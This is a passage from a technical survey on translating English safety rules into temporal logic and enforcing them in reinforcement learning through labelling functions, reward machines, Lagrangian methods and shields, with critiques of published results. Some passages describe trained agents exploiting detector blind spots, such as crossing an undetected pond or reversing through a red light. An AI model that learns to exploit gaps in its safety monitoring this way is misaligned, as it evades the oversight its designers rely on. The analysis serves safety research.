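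Constrained decoding didn't guarantee valid syntax either. Andresel and colleagues note that their decoding tool does not always produce a complete formula. A formula will also be incomplete if the model reaches its length limit before finishing it.

Qwen2.5-14B, a stronger model, started with 95.7% valid syntax and 68.5% correct meaning. Adding the grammar to the prompt and constraining the decoding raised valid syntax to 97.1% but lowered correct meaning to 50.0%. The best configuration left the grammar out of the prompt and used retrieved examples, reaching 78.6% correct meaning.

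Some of the remaining errors would be serious in a safety rule. LTLGuard translated "p and q should not be both true" as ¬(p ∧ q), which restricts only the first step of the episode because it has no G in front. All three configurations tested for sensitivity to wording mistranslated "No message is left undelivered", and two produced G(delivered), which leaves out the message.

### What retrieved examples add

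Retrieved examples work best when they resemble the sentences being translated. Andresel and colleagues ran LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B on the 36 sentences from nl2spec, 15 of which matched the structure of a stored example. The system translated 75.0% of the 36 as the experts intended. When the researchers removed the matching examples, the score fell to 50.0%, or 63.9% if other reasonable readings also counted as correct.

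The stored examples also determine how LTLGuard interprets an ambiguous sentence. For "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the benchmark's formula begins with ¬(a ∧ b), which is true when at least one of the two is false. LTLGuard produced the same reading when its store contained a near-copy of the sentence, but without the near-copy it used ¬a ∧ ¬b, which is true only when both are false. When the researchers changed the stored formula, the output changed with it.

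A designer could use stored pairs of sentences and formulas to record decisions about meaning. If "after" should always mean "for the rest of the episode", a few pairs can teach the translator that reading. But a mistake in a pair can spread to every similar rule.

LTLGuard also checks a set of formulas for contradictions. Given "every request must be granted", "some request will be made" and "no request shall be granted", the model translated the last as G ¬request, which bans requests instead of grants. The checker found that this formula contradicted the one requiring a request. But the three English sentences also contradict one another, so the contradiction alone didn't show that the translation was wrong. The checker would not flag a mistranslated rule that was consistent with the others.

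### Choosing from fixed answers

Schön and colleagues avoid generating text altogether. Their translator asks a fixed set of questions about the sentence and selects an answer to each. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether the robot must visit a place, which place, whether it must avoid a place, and which place. The answers give

F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2

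Every combination of answers produces a valid formula, and the model is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. On a new benchmark for a mine rover, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model in the comparison. The researchers point out that a formula with valid syntax can still have the wrong meaning. If the model wrongly selects street 5 as the place to avoid, the formula is still valid. And if the questions don't cover the intended rule, no combination of answers can produce it.

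For nested rules, a second version builds the formula from the outside in, choosing one operator or proposition for each open position. An early mistake affects everything below it. Schön and colleagues illustrate this version with a rule that bars a robot from parking lot 2 once it has been at street 5, until it gets to house 4. Their formula is

G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4))

This uses strong until again, so it adds a duty to reach house 4, which the user may or may not have intended.

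### Results with larger recent models

Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 15 requirements from real software documents, with two worked examples in the prompt. Each model translated every requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that current general-purpose models can achieve "practically significant performance" without special training.

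This is encouraging because the requirements were not simplified for the test. But 15 requirements are a small sample, and they describe software rather than learning agents. The six models are all from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Newcomb and Ochoa scored the models with pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and with pass@3 and pass@5, the chance of at least one correct answer in three or five attempts. If a model gets a requirement right in three of its five attempts, its pass@1 is 0.6, but its pass@3 is 1, because any three of those attempts include a correct one. For a safety rule, the higher pass@3 helps only if someone can recognise the correct formula. The researchers had each model explain which phrase corresponds to which part of the formula, much as nl2spec does, so people without training in logic could check the result.

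Large models can still translate requirements badly when they have to use a system's own proposition names. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), the 2024 model GPT-4o translated only 14.7% of such requirements correctly with five examples in the prompt, although 78.2% of its formulas were valid. It often used names that did not match the ones supplied, or invented new ones.

### Tests with reinforcement learners

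Almost all of this work ends once the formula is produced. Liu and colleagues passed Lang2LTL's output to a planner, which computes a route from a known map, and mentioned reinforcement learning only as a compatible use. The studies of nl2spec, NL2TL and LTLGuard did not use a reinforcement learner, and neither did Newcomb and Ochoa or Schön and colleagues. The scores therefore do not measure how a trained agent would behave under the translated rules.

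In *Learning a natural-language to LTL executable semantic parser for grounded robotics*, Wang, Ross and colleagues (2020) trained a translator without giving it any correct formulas. Each sentence came with three recordings of a robot carrying it out in a Minecraft-like grid. The translator proposed a formula for the sentence. A second network, which had already learned to carry out LTL formulas through reinforcement learning, then estimated how likely the recorded behaviour was under that formula. The translator received a higher reward when the recordings were more likely, and no reward if the formula ruled out any of them. One version of the translator also used reinforcement learning to learn from this reward.

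The system cannot express a safety rule, however, because its logic has no "not". It has "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until", with propositions such as tree, flag and apple. Making more propositions true can therefore never turn a satisfied formula into a violated one, but a ban on visiting the tree must fail when "tree" becomes true. Wang and colleagues left negation out because people describing the robot's behaviour rarely produced sentences that needed it. The recordings showed what the robot did, and an observer has little reason to mention places it never went.

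Their results also show that an agent's success may reveal little about the translation. The table compares two versions. One was trained by reinforcement learning, with an added component that reconstructs the original sentence; the other was trained on correct formulas. Both were scored on computer-generated sentences.

| Measure | Trained by reinforcement learning | Trained on correct formulas |
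|---|---|---|
| Formula equivalent to the correct one | 8.7% | 91.3% |
| Formula accepts all the recorded behaviour | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Agent behaves correctly when given the formula | 41.3% | 36.7% |

The agent did slightly better when most of its formulas were wrong than when most were right. Many of the wrong formulas were close enough to produce suitable behaviour in the test environments. In one case, the correct formula required the robot to keep returning to the flag and to keep getting the orange, but a translator trained by a related method produced a formula that required only one or the other. A robot that does both satisfies both formulas, so the mistake could not be detected from the recordings.

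## Connecting the rule's terms to what the agent observes

In the shallow-water example from the introduction, a correct formula gives no protection if the labelling function fails to detect the water. Most of the translation scores in the previous section do not measure this kind of error, because the test sentences came with ready-made propositions.

Designers have four main ways to obtain a labelling function.

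| Source of labels | How it decides "the agent is on water" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator state | Looks up the type of tile under the agent | Rarely available outside the simulator |
| Hand-written code | Applies a test to sensor readings, such as a threshold | Someone has to write and tune it for each environment |
| Code written by a language model | Applies a test that the model wrote | The model may guess facts about the environment |
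| Vision-language model | Answers a question about a camera image | Its accuracy varies widely between propositions |

### Labelling code written by a language model

In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn a task description into a reward machine, Python labelling functions and a short instruction for each state of the machine. In their DoorKey task, an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The generated machine gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. If the agent loses the key before opening the door, it receives a penalty of 0.2 and the machine returns to its first state. The labelling function for "has_key" is a single line of code that checks whether the agent is carrying a key.

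During training, the agent receives these rewards in addition to the environment's own. It also receives an embedding of the current instruction, which helps it apply what it learned from "pick up a blue key" to a task involving a red one.

A second model, the critic, checks that every event has a matching function, that the function is true exactly when the event occurs, and that the machine's states lead to a solution. The first model then revises its work. A person can take over as critic in any round, and some tasks required this. One machine did not account for the agent dropping its key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot-arm tasks, the original reward values could lead the arm to grasp an object without moving it to its destination.

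Code that works on one map may depend on that map's layout. In a task with two locked doors, the function for "entered_goal_room" returns true when the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid. If the goal room were elsewhere, the function would label the wrong columns. An agent learning a task might recover, because the environment separately rewards it for finishing. But if a designer reused the function for the rule "never enter the goal room", the agent would learn to avoid the wrong columns, and no other signal would correct it.

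The experiments averaged three training runs per task. On three long grid tasks, the agent with generated machines earned near-perfect reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, with or without a curiosity bonus, and neither did a language model that chose the actions. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, the agent learned over 10 million steps to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. On most of the robot-arm tasks, it did better than an agent rewarded only at the end. The researchers then had open models write machines and code for 1,000 more grid tasks. Larger models were judged correct more often, but the judge was another language model, which may have made mistakes.

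In the grid tasks, the labelling functions read the simulator's internal state, so they would not work on a robot that has only a camera. Creus Castanver and colleagues also tried an image-based reward, which used the 2021 model CLIP to compare each picture of the grid with a description of the goal, but the agent made no progress.

### Labels from images

Parac and Ardon (2026) had more success with narrower questions in *RM-VLM*. A language model writes the propositions and a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, then answers questions about single propositions, such as whether the agent's cell is on a red object. The researchers used the open model Gemma-4-31B for both jobs. Because querying it at every step would be slow, they trained a small network to imitate its labels.

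They tested the labels in a grid seen from above (GeoGrid), a scene with a robot arm, a drawer and a window (OGBench-Scene), and a room seen in first person (MiniWorld-Pickup). Precision in the table is the share of reported events that happened, and recall is the share of real events that the model reported.

| Labels from Gemma-4-31B | How often the propositions are true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
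|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 6.3% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | 1.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| OGBench-Scene | 38.3% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 85.3% |
| "Window is fully open" in OGBench-Scene | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when the events it looks for are rare. In MiniWorld-Pickup, a detector that never reported anything would be 99% accurate. For a prohibition, recall matters most, because the agent receives no cost for a forbidden event that the detector misses.

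The small network corrected almost all of the errors in GeoGrid, and its accuracy rounded to 100.0%. But its recall for the open window was 37.6%, even lower than the original model's. This is probably because training on many labels averages out scattered mistakes but reproduces consistent ones.

On all 12 tasks, RM-VLM outperformed methods that asked the vision-language model to judge the whole task at once. Bad labels limited it on some tasks. When the robot arm had to close the drawer and window and then lock both, it succeeded in 53% of episodes with the model's labels, compared with 97% with the true labels. But a different learning algorithm reached 92% with labels from the same model, so the labels alone do not explain the low score.

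The agents in these experiments trained on machines written by experts. In a separate test, machines written by the language model matched the experts' in 114 of 120 runs, and the other six were malformed.

### From tasks to prohibitions

Both systems mainly specify tasks. The machines printed in Creus Castanver and colleagues' paper penalise lost progress, such as dropping a key, but contain no bans. Two of Parac and Ardon's tasks include bans, "always avoid triangles" in GeoGrid and "never pick up a box" in MiniWorld-Pickup. The language model wrote a correct machine for both tasks in all ten attempts. It can express a ban as a transition to a rejecting state, which ends the episode.

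Agents succeeded in 95% of episodes on the triangle task and 56% on the box task. With true labels, success on the box task rose only to 58%, so detection was not the main obstacle. Unfinished tasks and violations of the ban both count as failures, so the success rate does not show how often an agent picked up a box.

The methods for writing machines and labelling propositions also work for prohibitions, but a missed event has a different effect. If the detector misses a key, the agent doesn't receive the reward it earned, and the poor results give the designer a reason to investigate. If it misses water, the agent receives no cost for entering it, and the record shows fewer violations than the agent committed.

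### Counting missed and false violations

Suppose the rule is simply "never step on water", with a cost of 1 for each step on water. The detector misses 5% of water steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of all other steps. Over 10,000 steps, 200 of them on water, the expected counts are:

- missed violations: 0.05 × 200 = 10
- false violations: 0.01 × 9,800 = 98
- total recorded cost: 190 + 98 = 288

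About a third of the recorded cost comes from false alarms, and that share grows as the agent improves. An agent that never touches water would still record 100 violations in 10,000 steps, or one per 100-step episode. It could not meet a budget of 0.1 violations per episode unless it found a way to avoid the false alarms. If the designer raised the budget to 2 to allow for them, the agent could spend about one step per episode on real water.

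The distribution of the misses matters too. If they fall at random, each water step still costs 0.95 on average, and the agent has good reason to avoid water. But the same 5% could come from one shaded pond that the detector always misses. Crossing that pond adds no cost, so if it lies on a shortcut, training may teach the agent to cross it. The detector could then miss nearly all of the trained agent's water steps, despite missing only 5% in the original test.

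### One missed event in a rule with memory

The grass-and-water rule depends on a record of the past, so a single error can affect many later steps. In the six-step trace from the introduction, suppose the detector recognises water perfectly but misses the one step on grass. Each later step on water then gets a cost of 0 instead of 1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
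| Ground | plain | grass | plain | water | water | goal |
| Recorded label | none | none | none | water | water | goal |
| Correct automaton state | no grass yet | grass seen | grass seen | rule broken | rule broken | rule broken |
| Recorded automaton state | no grass yet | no grass yet | no grass yet | no grass yet | no grass yet | no grass yet |
| Correct cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

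The rule is now switched off for the rest of the episode, unless the agent crosses grass again and the detector notices.

Suppose the agent crosses one grass tile and then spends 20 steps on water in each of 1,000 episodes. A detector that misses 5% of grass steps will leave about 50 episodes with no recorded violation, so their 1,000 water steps will have no cost. A detector that misses 5% of water steps at random also leaves 1,000 steps without a cost, but they are spread across so many episodes that practically every episode still has a recorded violation.

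False alarms accumulate as well. If the detector wrongly reports grass on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After the first false report, the agent is penalized for entering water that the rule allows it to enter.

Parac and Ardon found the same build-up in experiments with artificial noise. They flipped each correct GeoGrid label for the triangle task with a fixed probability. When the agent accepted every label as true, flipping 0.5% of them put the reward machine in a wrong state in 11% of episodes. This rose to 37% of episodes with 2% of labels flipped and 64% with 5% flipped.

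### Keeping track of the rule with unreliable labels

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) examines two common ways of handling uncertain labels. One is to treat each proposition as true if its probability is at least 50%. In the paper's traffic-light example, an agent has to drive through an intersection without running a red light, but its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses. If the light is usually green, this method never labels a reversing agent as having run a red one. The agent therefore has an incentive to back through the intersection instead of waiting.

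The other method keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine and updates it at every step, as if each label were independent evidence. Suppose an agent stays on a patch that has a 30% chance of being grass. The method gives a 30% chance that the agent has touched grass after one step, 51% (1 − 0.7²) after two, and about 66% after three. The true chance is still 30%, because the agent is on the same patch at every step.

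The paper recommends predicting the state of the machine directly from everything the agent has observed. For the grass-and-water rule, a network would estimate the probability that the agent has already touched grass, instead of judging each tile and adding up the results. A larger study, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), found that this approach performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. The agent that treated its labels as correct often ran the red light in reverse, even though it was trained with the correct rewards and only its own record of events was unreliable.

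The recommended method has a practical drawback for safety rules. In all but the simplest environment, the researchers trained their predictors on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true machine states, and a different rule would need a new predictor. They warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn accurately. Water after grass would be one such transition in data from a cautious agent.

As a compromise, RM-VLM keeps labels for separate propositions but combines them with the detector's known error rates and with facts about which labels can occur together. In GeoGrid, for example, every object has both a colour and a shape. In one worked example, if the detector outputs "red" but no shape, the method still gives a 94% chance that the agent has not reached a red object. If the detector outputs "red" and "circle", the method gives an 84% chance that it has. The table shows success on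 the triangle task with artificial noise.

| Labels flipped | Labels accepted as true | Independent updates | RM-VLM's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| 2% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 5% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

Estimating the error rates requires episodes with correct labels, and a bad estimate can hurt performance. On another GeoGrid task with 5% noise, success fell from 52% to zero when the researchers set the method's assumed noise rate to twice the true rate.

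Other researchers learn the machine itself from experience. Parac and Nodari (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn one from noisy labels and report results comparable to those with handcrafted machines. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn both the machine and the labelling function from observations and rewards. Their method's advantage over standard recurrent networks was clearest on tasks with items to avoid, which they attribute to the immediate penalty for each violation. That penalty has to be correct from the start, so the method cannot replace translating a rule that has no cost function yet.

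## Turning the formula into a training signal

Given a formula and a labelling function, a program can monitor each episode and penalize the agent whenever it breaks the rule. The examples in this section assume that the labels are correct.

### The automaton for the grass-and-water rule

The automaton for G(grass → G ¬water) starts every episode in the state "no grass yet". It reads the label of each step and moves according to this table, which assumes that no tile is both grass and water.

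| Current state | Grass | Water | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grass yet | Grass seen | No grass yet | No grass yet |
| Grass seen | Grass seen | Rule broken | Grass seen |
| Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

The designer also has to decide how much to charge. Two common conventions give different totals on the six-step trace.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Total |
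|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | plain | grass | plain | water | water | goal | |
| State after the step | no grass yet | grass seen | grass seen | rule broken | rule broken | rule broken | |
| One charge at the first violation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One charge per forbidden step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A designer might instead make the mistake of adding 1 for every step spent in "rule broken". The total would then be 3, because the automaton never leaves that state, and the agent would be penalized for stepping onto the goal.

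If the cost applies only to the first violation in an episode, an agent already in the water has no incentive to leave. Applying the cost at every step in the water creates that incentive, but the average cost per episode then no longer equals the fraction of episodes with a violation.

Both conventions give the agent no warning before it breaks the rule. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proposed an extra cost for moving closer to a violation. They give each automaton state q a potential

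Φ(q) = (1/2)^(T(q)/B)

where T(q) is the average number of steps from q to the next violation and B is a baseline that the designer sets. Suppose B is 20, and a violation comes on average 60 steps after "no grass yet" and 20 steps after "grass seen". The potentials are 0.125 and 0.5. Without discounting, stepping onto grass adds a cost of 0.375, or a fraction of that if the designer scales it down. Grass is permitted, though, so the designer should check the budget against the original cost, without this extra term.

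### Combining the environment and the automaton

The agent cannot tell from its position alone whether it has touched grass. Suppose it stands beside a stream with the goal on the other side. Wading across earns a reward of 10, while the detour over a bridge earns 6. Wading breaks the rule and incurs a cost of 1 only in the half of episodes where the agent started on grass.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost |
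|---|---|---|
| Always wade | 10 | 0.5 |
| Never wade | 6 | 0 |
| Wade with a 50% chance | 8 | 0.25 |
| Wade only if no grass so far | 8 | 0 |

A policy whose only input is the agent's position can follow any of these rules except the last. Under that rule, the same step into the same water sometimes has a cost of 1 during training and sometimes a cost of 0, and the agent's position doesn't explain the difference.

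The standard remedy is to train on the product of the environment and the automaton. Each state of the product pairs an environment state with an automaton state, such as (beside the stream, grass seen). The two situations at the stream are now different states, so the policy can learn a different action for each. The cost also depends only on the current pair and the action, as a constrained Markov decision process requires.

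The product can be large. A grid with 100 positions has up to 300 product states for this rule, and up to 24,300 for five rules with three automaton states each. A neural network does not need a separate entry for each product state, because it can take the automaton state as a few extra inputs.

Quint and colleagues tested this in 12 simulated robot environments, training the same algorithm with and without the automaton state as an input. The agent that received the state committed fewer violations at the end of training in nine environments and earned more reward in seven. The rule in these tests concerned only the distance to hazards, which the automaton recorded in ten levels. The gains therefore suggest that a compact summary of the danger helps, but they do not measure the value of remembering past events.

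A policy trained on one product is specific to one rule. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, train a single policy for many formulas by describing each automaton state in terms of what the agent still has to do. For example, the grass-and-water rule reduces to G ¬water once the agent has touched grass, and the rule "no water after sand" reduces to the same formula once it has touched sand. A policy that has learned one rule could therefore apply the same behaviour to the other.

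### The Lagrangian method

The agent now receives a reward and a cost at each step, but most learning algorithms maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method combines the two:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − κ)

R(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and cost of policy π, and κ is the budget. The nonnegative multiplier λ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels out.

This works because the policy is, in effect, playing against an opponent who chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the within-budget policy with the highest reward.

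Training approximates this contest by alternating between two updates. The algorithm first holds λ fixed and improves the policy's score on reward minus λ times cost. It then holds the policy fixed and moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C(π) − κ), so the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĉ − κ))

where Ĉ is the average cost measured in the latest episodes and α is a step size. The multiplier rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls, though never below zero, when the cost is under it.

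Suppose κ is 0.1, α is 2 and λ starts at 0. In each episode, the agent can make a forbidden crossing, which has a cost of 1. Crossing adds 0.5 to the reward on some maps and 1.2 on others.

| Update | Measured cost | Calculation | New λ | Net value of the 0.5 crossing | Net value of the 1.2 crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 + 2(0.6 − 0.1) | 1.0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.0 + 2(0.3 − 0.1) | 1.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
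| 3 | 0.05 | 1.4 + 2(0.05 − 0.1) | 1.3 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

After the first update, crossing is still worthwhile on the maps with the larger gain. After the second, it isn't worthwhile on either kind of map, and the cost falls below the budget. The multiplier then starts to decrease. If it drops below 1.2, crossing becomes worthwhile again on the maps with the larger gain, so the agent may go back to breaking the rule until the cost exceeds the budget again.

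With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. It rises after every batch of episodes that contains a recorded violation. The update uses only recorded costs, so violations that the formula or detector misses do not raise the multiplier.

### PPO-LTL

PPO-LTL, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this scheme to rules in LTL. It builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action was than average. PPO makes better-than-average actions more likely but clips each update so that the policy does not change too much at once.

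PPO-LTL replaces the advantage with a mixed advantage, which is the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Each rule has its own multiplier λ. If a forbidden crossing has a reward advantage of 0.5, a cost advantage of 1 and a multiplier of 1.3, its mixed advantage is −0.8, so the update makes crossing less likely.

The costs come from limit-deterministic Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton reads an endless trace and accepts it if the run visits certain states infinitely often. It can therefore handle formulas such as F G dry, which requires the agent to eventually reach dry ground and stay dry from then on. A limit-deterministic automaton has two parts. Within each part, the label alone determines the next state. The only choice is when to jump from the first part to the second, which can happen at most once. For F G dry, jumping means guessing that the agent will stay dry from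 then on. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the agent. The grass-and-water rule needs no jump, and its three-state automaton is enough.

Each rule has a monitor that weights the cost of a violation by the importance the designer assigned to the rule. PPO-LTL sums these costs and reports them alongside the reward. The extra work lengthens training by about 4% in one environment and 1% in the other.

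Zhang and colleagues describe no translation from English, so their experiments test only the stages that follow it.

#### The Zones experiment

In Zones, a simulated robot moves between coloured areas under rules such as "avoid blue until green". Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times for 200,000 steps. PPO-LTL-A is a stricter version of their method, and PPO-LTL-B is a looser one.

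| Method | Reward | Wall-hit rate | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraints | 17.95 | 3.7% | – |
| PPO-Mask, which overrides imminent unsafe actions | 10.14 | 6.0% | – |
| PPO-Shielding | 15.92 | 12.0% | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian, without LTL | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL-A | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.0048 |
| PPO-LTL-B | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.0018 |

These results do not show that PPO-LTL obeyed its rules better than the other methods. The only safety measure in the table is how often the robot hit a wall, and unconstrained PPO did best on that. Zhang and colleagues dismiss PPO-Lagrangian's high reward because it came with a rule-violation cost of 56.98, but they do not report the same cost for PPO-LTL. The final multipliers are also close to zero, so the rules had little influence on the updates by the end of training. The robot may have learned to stay within budget, or the monitors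 may have seldom recorded a cost.

#### The CARLA experiment

CARLA is a driving simulator. The rules here covered collisions, leaving the road, crossing lane markings and similar faults. Each method was trained three times for 100,000 steps. The table gives averages, with standard deviations after the ± sign. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two other safe-learning methods.

| Method | Collision rate | Number of collisions | Share of route completed |
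|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 ± 0.129 | 7.3 | 8.3% |
| TIRL-SAC | 0.336 ± 0.063 | 57.3 | 2.7% |
| PPO-Mask | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 38.0 | 1.0% |
| PPO-Shielding | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 164.3 | 7.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 103.0 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL-A | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 154.3 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL-B | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 10.0 | 23.6% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that PPO-LTL-A had the lowest collision rate, 45% below PPO's. But it averaged 154.3 collisions, compared with 8.0 for PPO. They define violation rates as events divided by steps, yet PPO's 8.0 collisions and average episode length of 4,030 steps do not give the reported rate of 0.262, so it is unclear what the rate measures. PPO-LTL-B looks stronger because it had few collisions and completed about three times as much of the route as any competing method, although it covered less than a quarter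 of the route.

Their additional tests raise doubts about how much the temporal rules contributed. When they removed the collision rule, the collision rate was 0.159, between the rates of the two full versions. One variant that penalized only collisions, with no temporal logic, completed 26.9% of the route with a collision rate of 0.193. With three runs per method and such large standard deviations, chance could account for many of these differences.

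### Safety rules that change during a task

The rule "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water" bans lava only until the agent reaches water. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents a method for such constraints. A program converts the formula into an automaton and finds the states from which the task can no longer succeed. In every other state, it forbids the labels that would lead directly to one of those states.

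| Rule | Automaton state | Constraint in that state |
|---|---|---|
| No lava before water | No water yet | ¬lava |
| No lava before water | Water seen | None |
| No water after grass | No grass yet | None |
| No water after grass | Grass seen | ¬water |

For each action, the agent learns to predict the future reward and the lowest safety value it will reach from then on. A safety value is positive when the agent satisfies the current constraint and negative when it does not, so an episode with safety values of 3, 1, −1 and 2 has a minimum of −1 and is unsafe. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted minimum is above zero.

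Manganaris and colleagues argue that a minimum is easier to learn than a sum of costs. To predict a sum, the agent has to estimate how many violations lie ahead, but to predict the sign of the minimum, it only has to estimate whether there will be any. When they replaced the minimum with a sum, success on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

The constraint still applies to an average. If chance affects the outcome, a policy could have a minimum of 0.5 in 90% of episodes and −1 in the other 10%. Its expected minimum would be 0.35, above the limit of zero, even though the policy breaks the rule in 10% of episodes.

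The agent also learns from failed attempts. If it sets out for one place and ends up at another, training treats the episode as a successful attempt to reach the second place. Without this technique, the success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%.

Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with two earlier methods on three simulated robots. The Logical Options Framework learns a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for each unsafe step. The reward-machine method ends the episode when the agent breaks the rule. In the fixed-constraint task, the robot had to reach a goal and always avoid one region. In the other task, it had to avoid the region only until it reached a first goal, and then reach a second. The table shows the share of test episodes that satisfied the whole formula.

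| Constraint | Robot | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Fixed | Quadcopter | 95% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Fixed | Four-legged "ant" | 85% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Disappearing | Point mass | 60% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Disappearing | Quadcopter | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Disappearing | Four-legged "ant" | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

The Logical Options Framework succeeded in over 90% of episodes when the robots had to visit two goals in order with no region to avoid, so its low scores here suggest that it struggled with the safety constraint. The reward-machine method failed on most tasks with or without a region to avoid, so its scores are weaker evidence about safety.

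ACQL's 60% for the point mass is an average of five training runs with very different results. The standard deviation across the runs was 54.8 percentage points, which is what three runs at 100% and two at 0% would give. A designer who trained only once could have gotten either 100% or 0%.

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to visit three places in a cabinet without touching the walls or table. The simulated arm succeeded in all 16 trials, and they then ran the same policy on a real arm. As with PPO-LTL, the formulas did not come from English sentences. They did not compare ACQL with a Lagrangian method like PPO-LTL, so it is hard to say which would suit a given rule better.

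### Blocking actions instead of charging for them

A shield prevents the agent from taking an action that would violate the formula. If the automaton is in "grass seen" and the tile ahead is water, the shield removes "move forward" from the available actions. A shielded agent can therefore obey the rule from its first episode, without the many violations a Lagrangian agent needs before it learns to avoid the water.

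The simplest version looks one step ahead. Quint and colleagues' program takes the agent's preferred action, checks which automaton state it would lead to, and switches to the next-best action if the result would be a violation. With this check, the agent committed no violations in their Atari games, where a safe action was always available.

A shield sometimes has to look more than one step ahead. On an icy slope above a pond, every action may lead to water, so the shield has to keep the agent off the slope. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how programs compute such a shield from a formal specification and a model of the environment that includes the probability of each outcome. Designers often don't have an accurate model.

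*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes this requirement by estimating the model from samples. If the agent's estimated chance of slipping on ice is between 5% and 15%, the shield assumes the worst case in that range. The paper proves that, with high confidence, the resulting shields keep the probability of satisfying an LTL formula above a chosen threshold. With more samples, the range narrows and the shield can permit more actions.

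An agent trained with a shield may not obey the rule once the shield is removed. Quint and colleagues blocked forbidden actions during training and then removed the block for testing. In Space Invaders, under a rule against moving in the same direction four times in a row, the agent committed 14.62 violations per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for an agent trained with no constraint. In Breakout, the same procedure reduced violations from 13.59 to 0.092 per 100 steps. A designer who uses a shield in training should therefore keep it in place afterwards or test the agent without it.

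### Which guarantees hold

A designer might hope for a guarantee that enough training will produce a nearly optimal policy. This is usually a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best achievable. The number of trials may depend on δ, ε and the size of the environment, but not on unknown details of how the environment behaves.

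Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that this is possible only for formulas whose truth can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. "No lava for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but G ¬lava does not, because no number of safe steps can confirm it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reached the same negative conclusion for safety specifications as a class.

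Their argument works for a robot that must never touch water and stands between two doors. At each step, it has to push one of them. One door leads to a dry room where the robot can stay forever, and the other drops it into a pond. Each push opens the door with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. If neither door opens during N practice pushes, the robot can only guess which is which. Yang, Littman and Carbin show that a PAC guarantee requires at least

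N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

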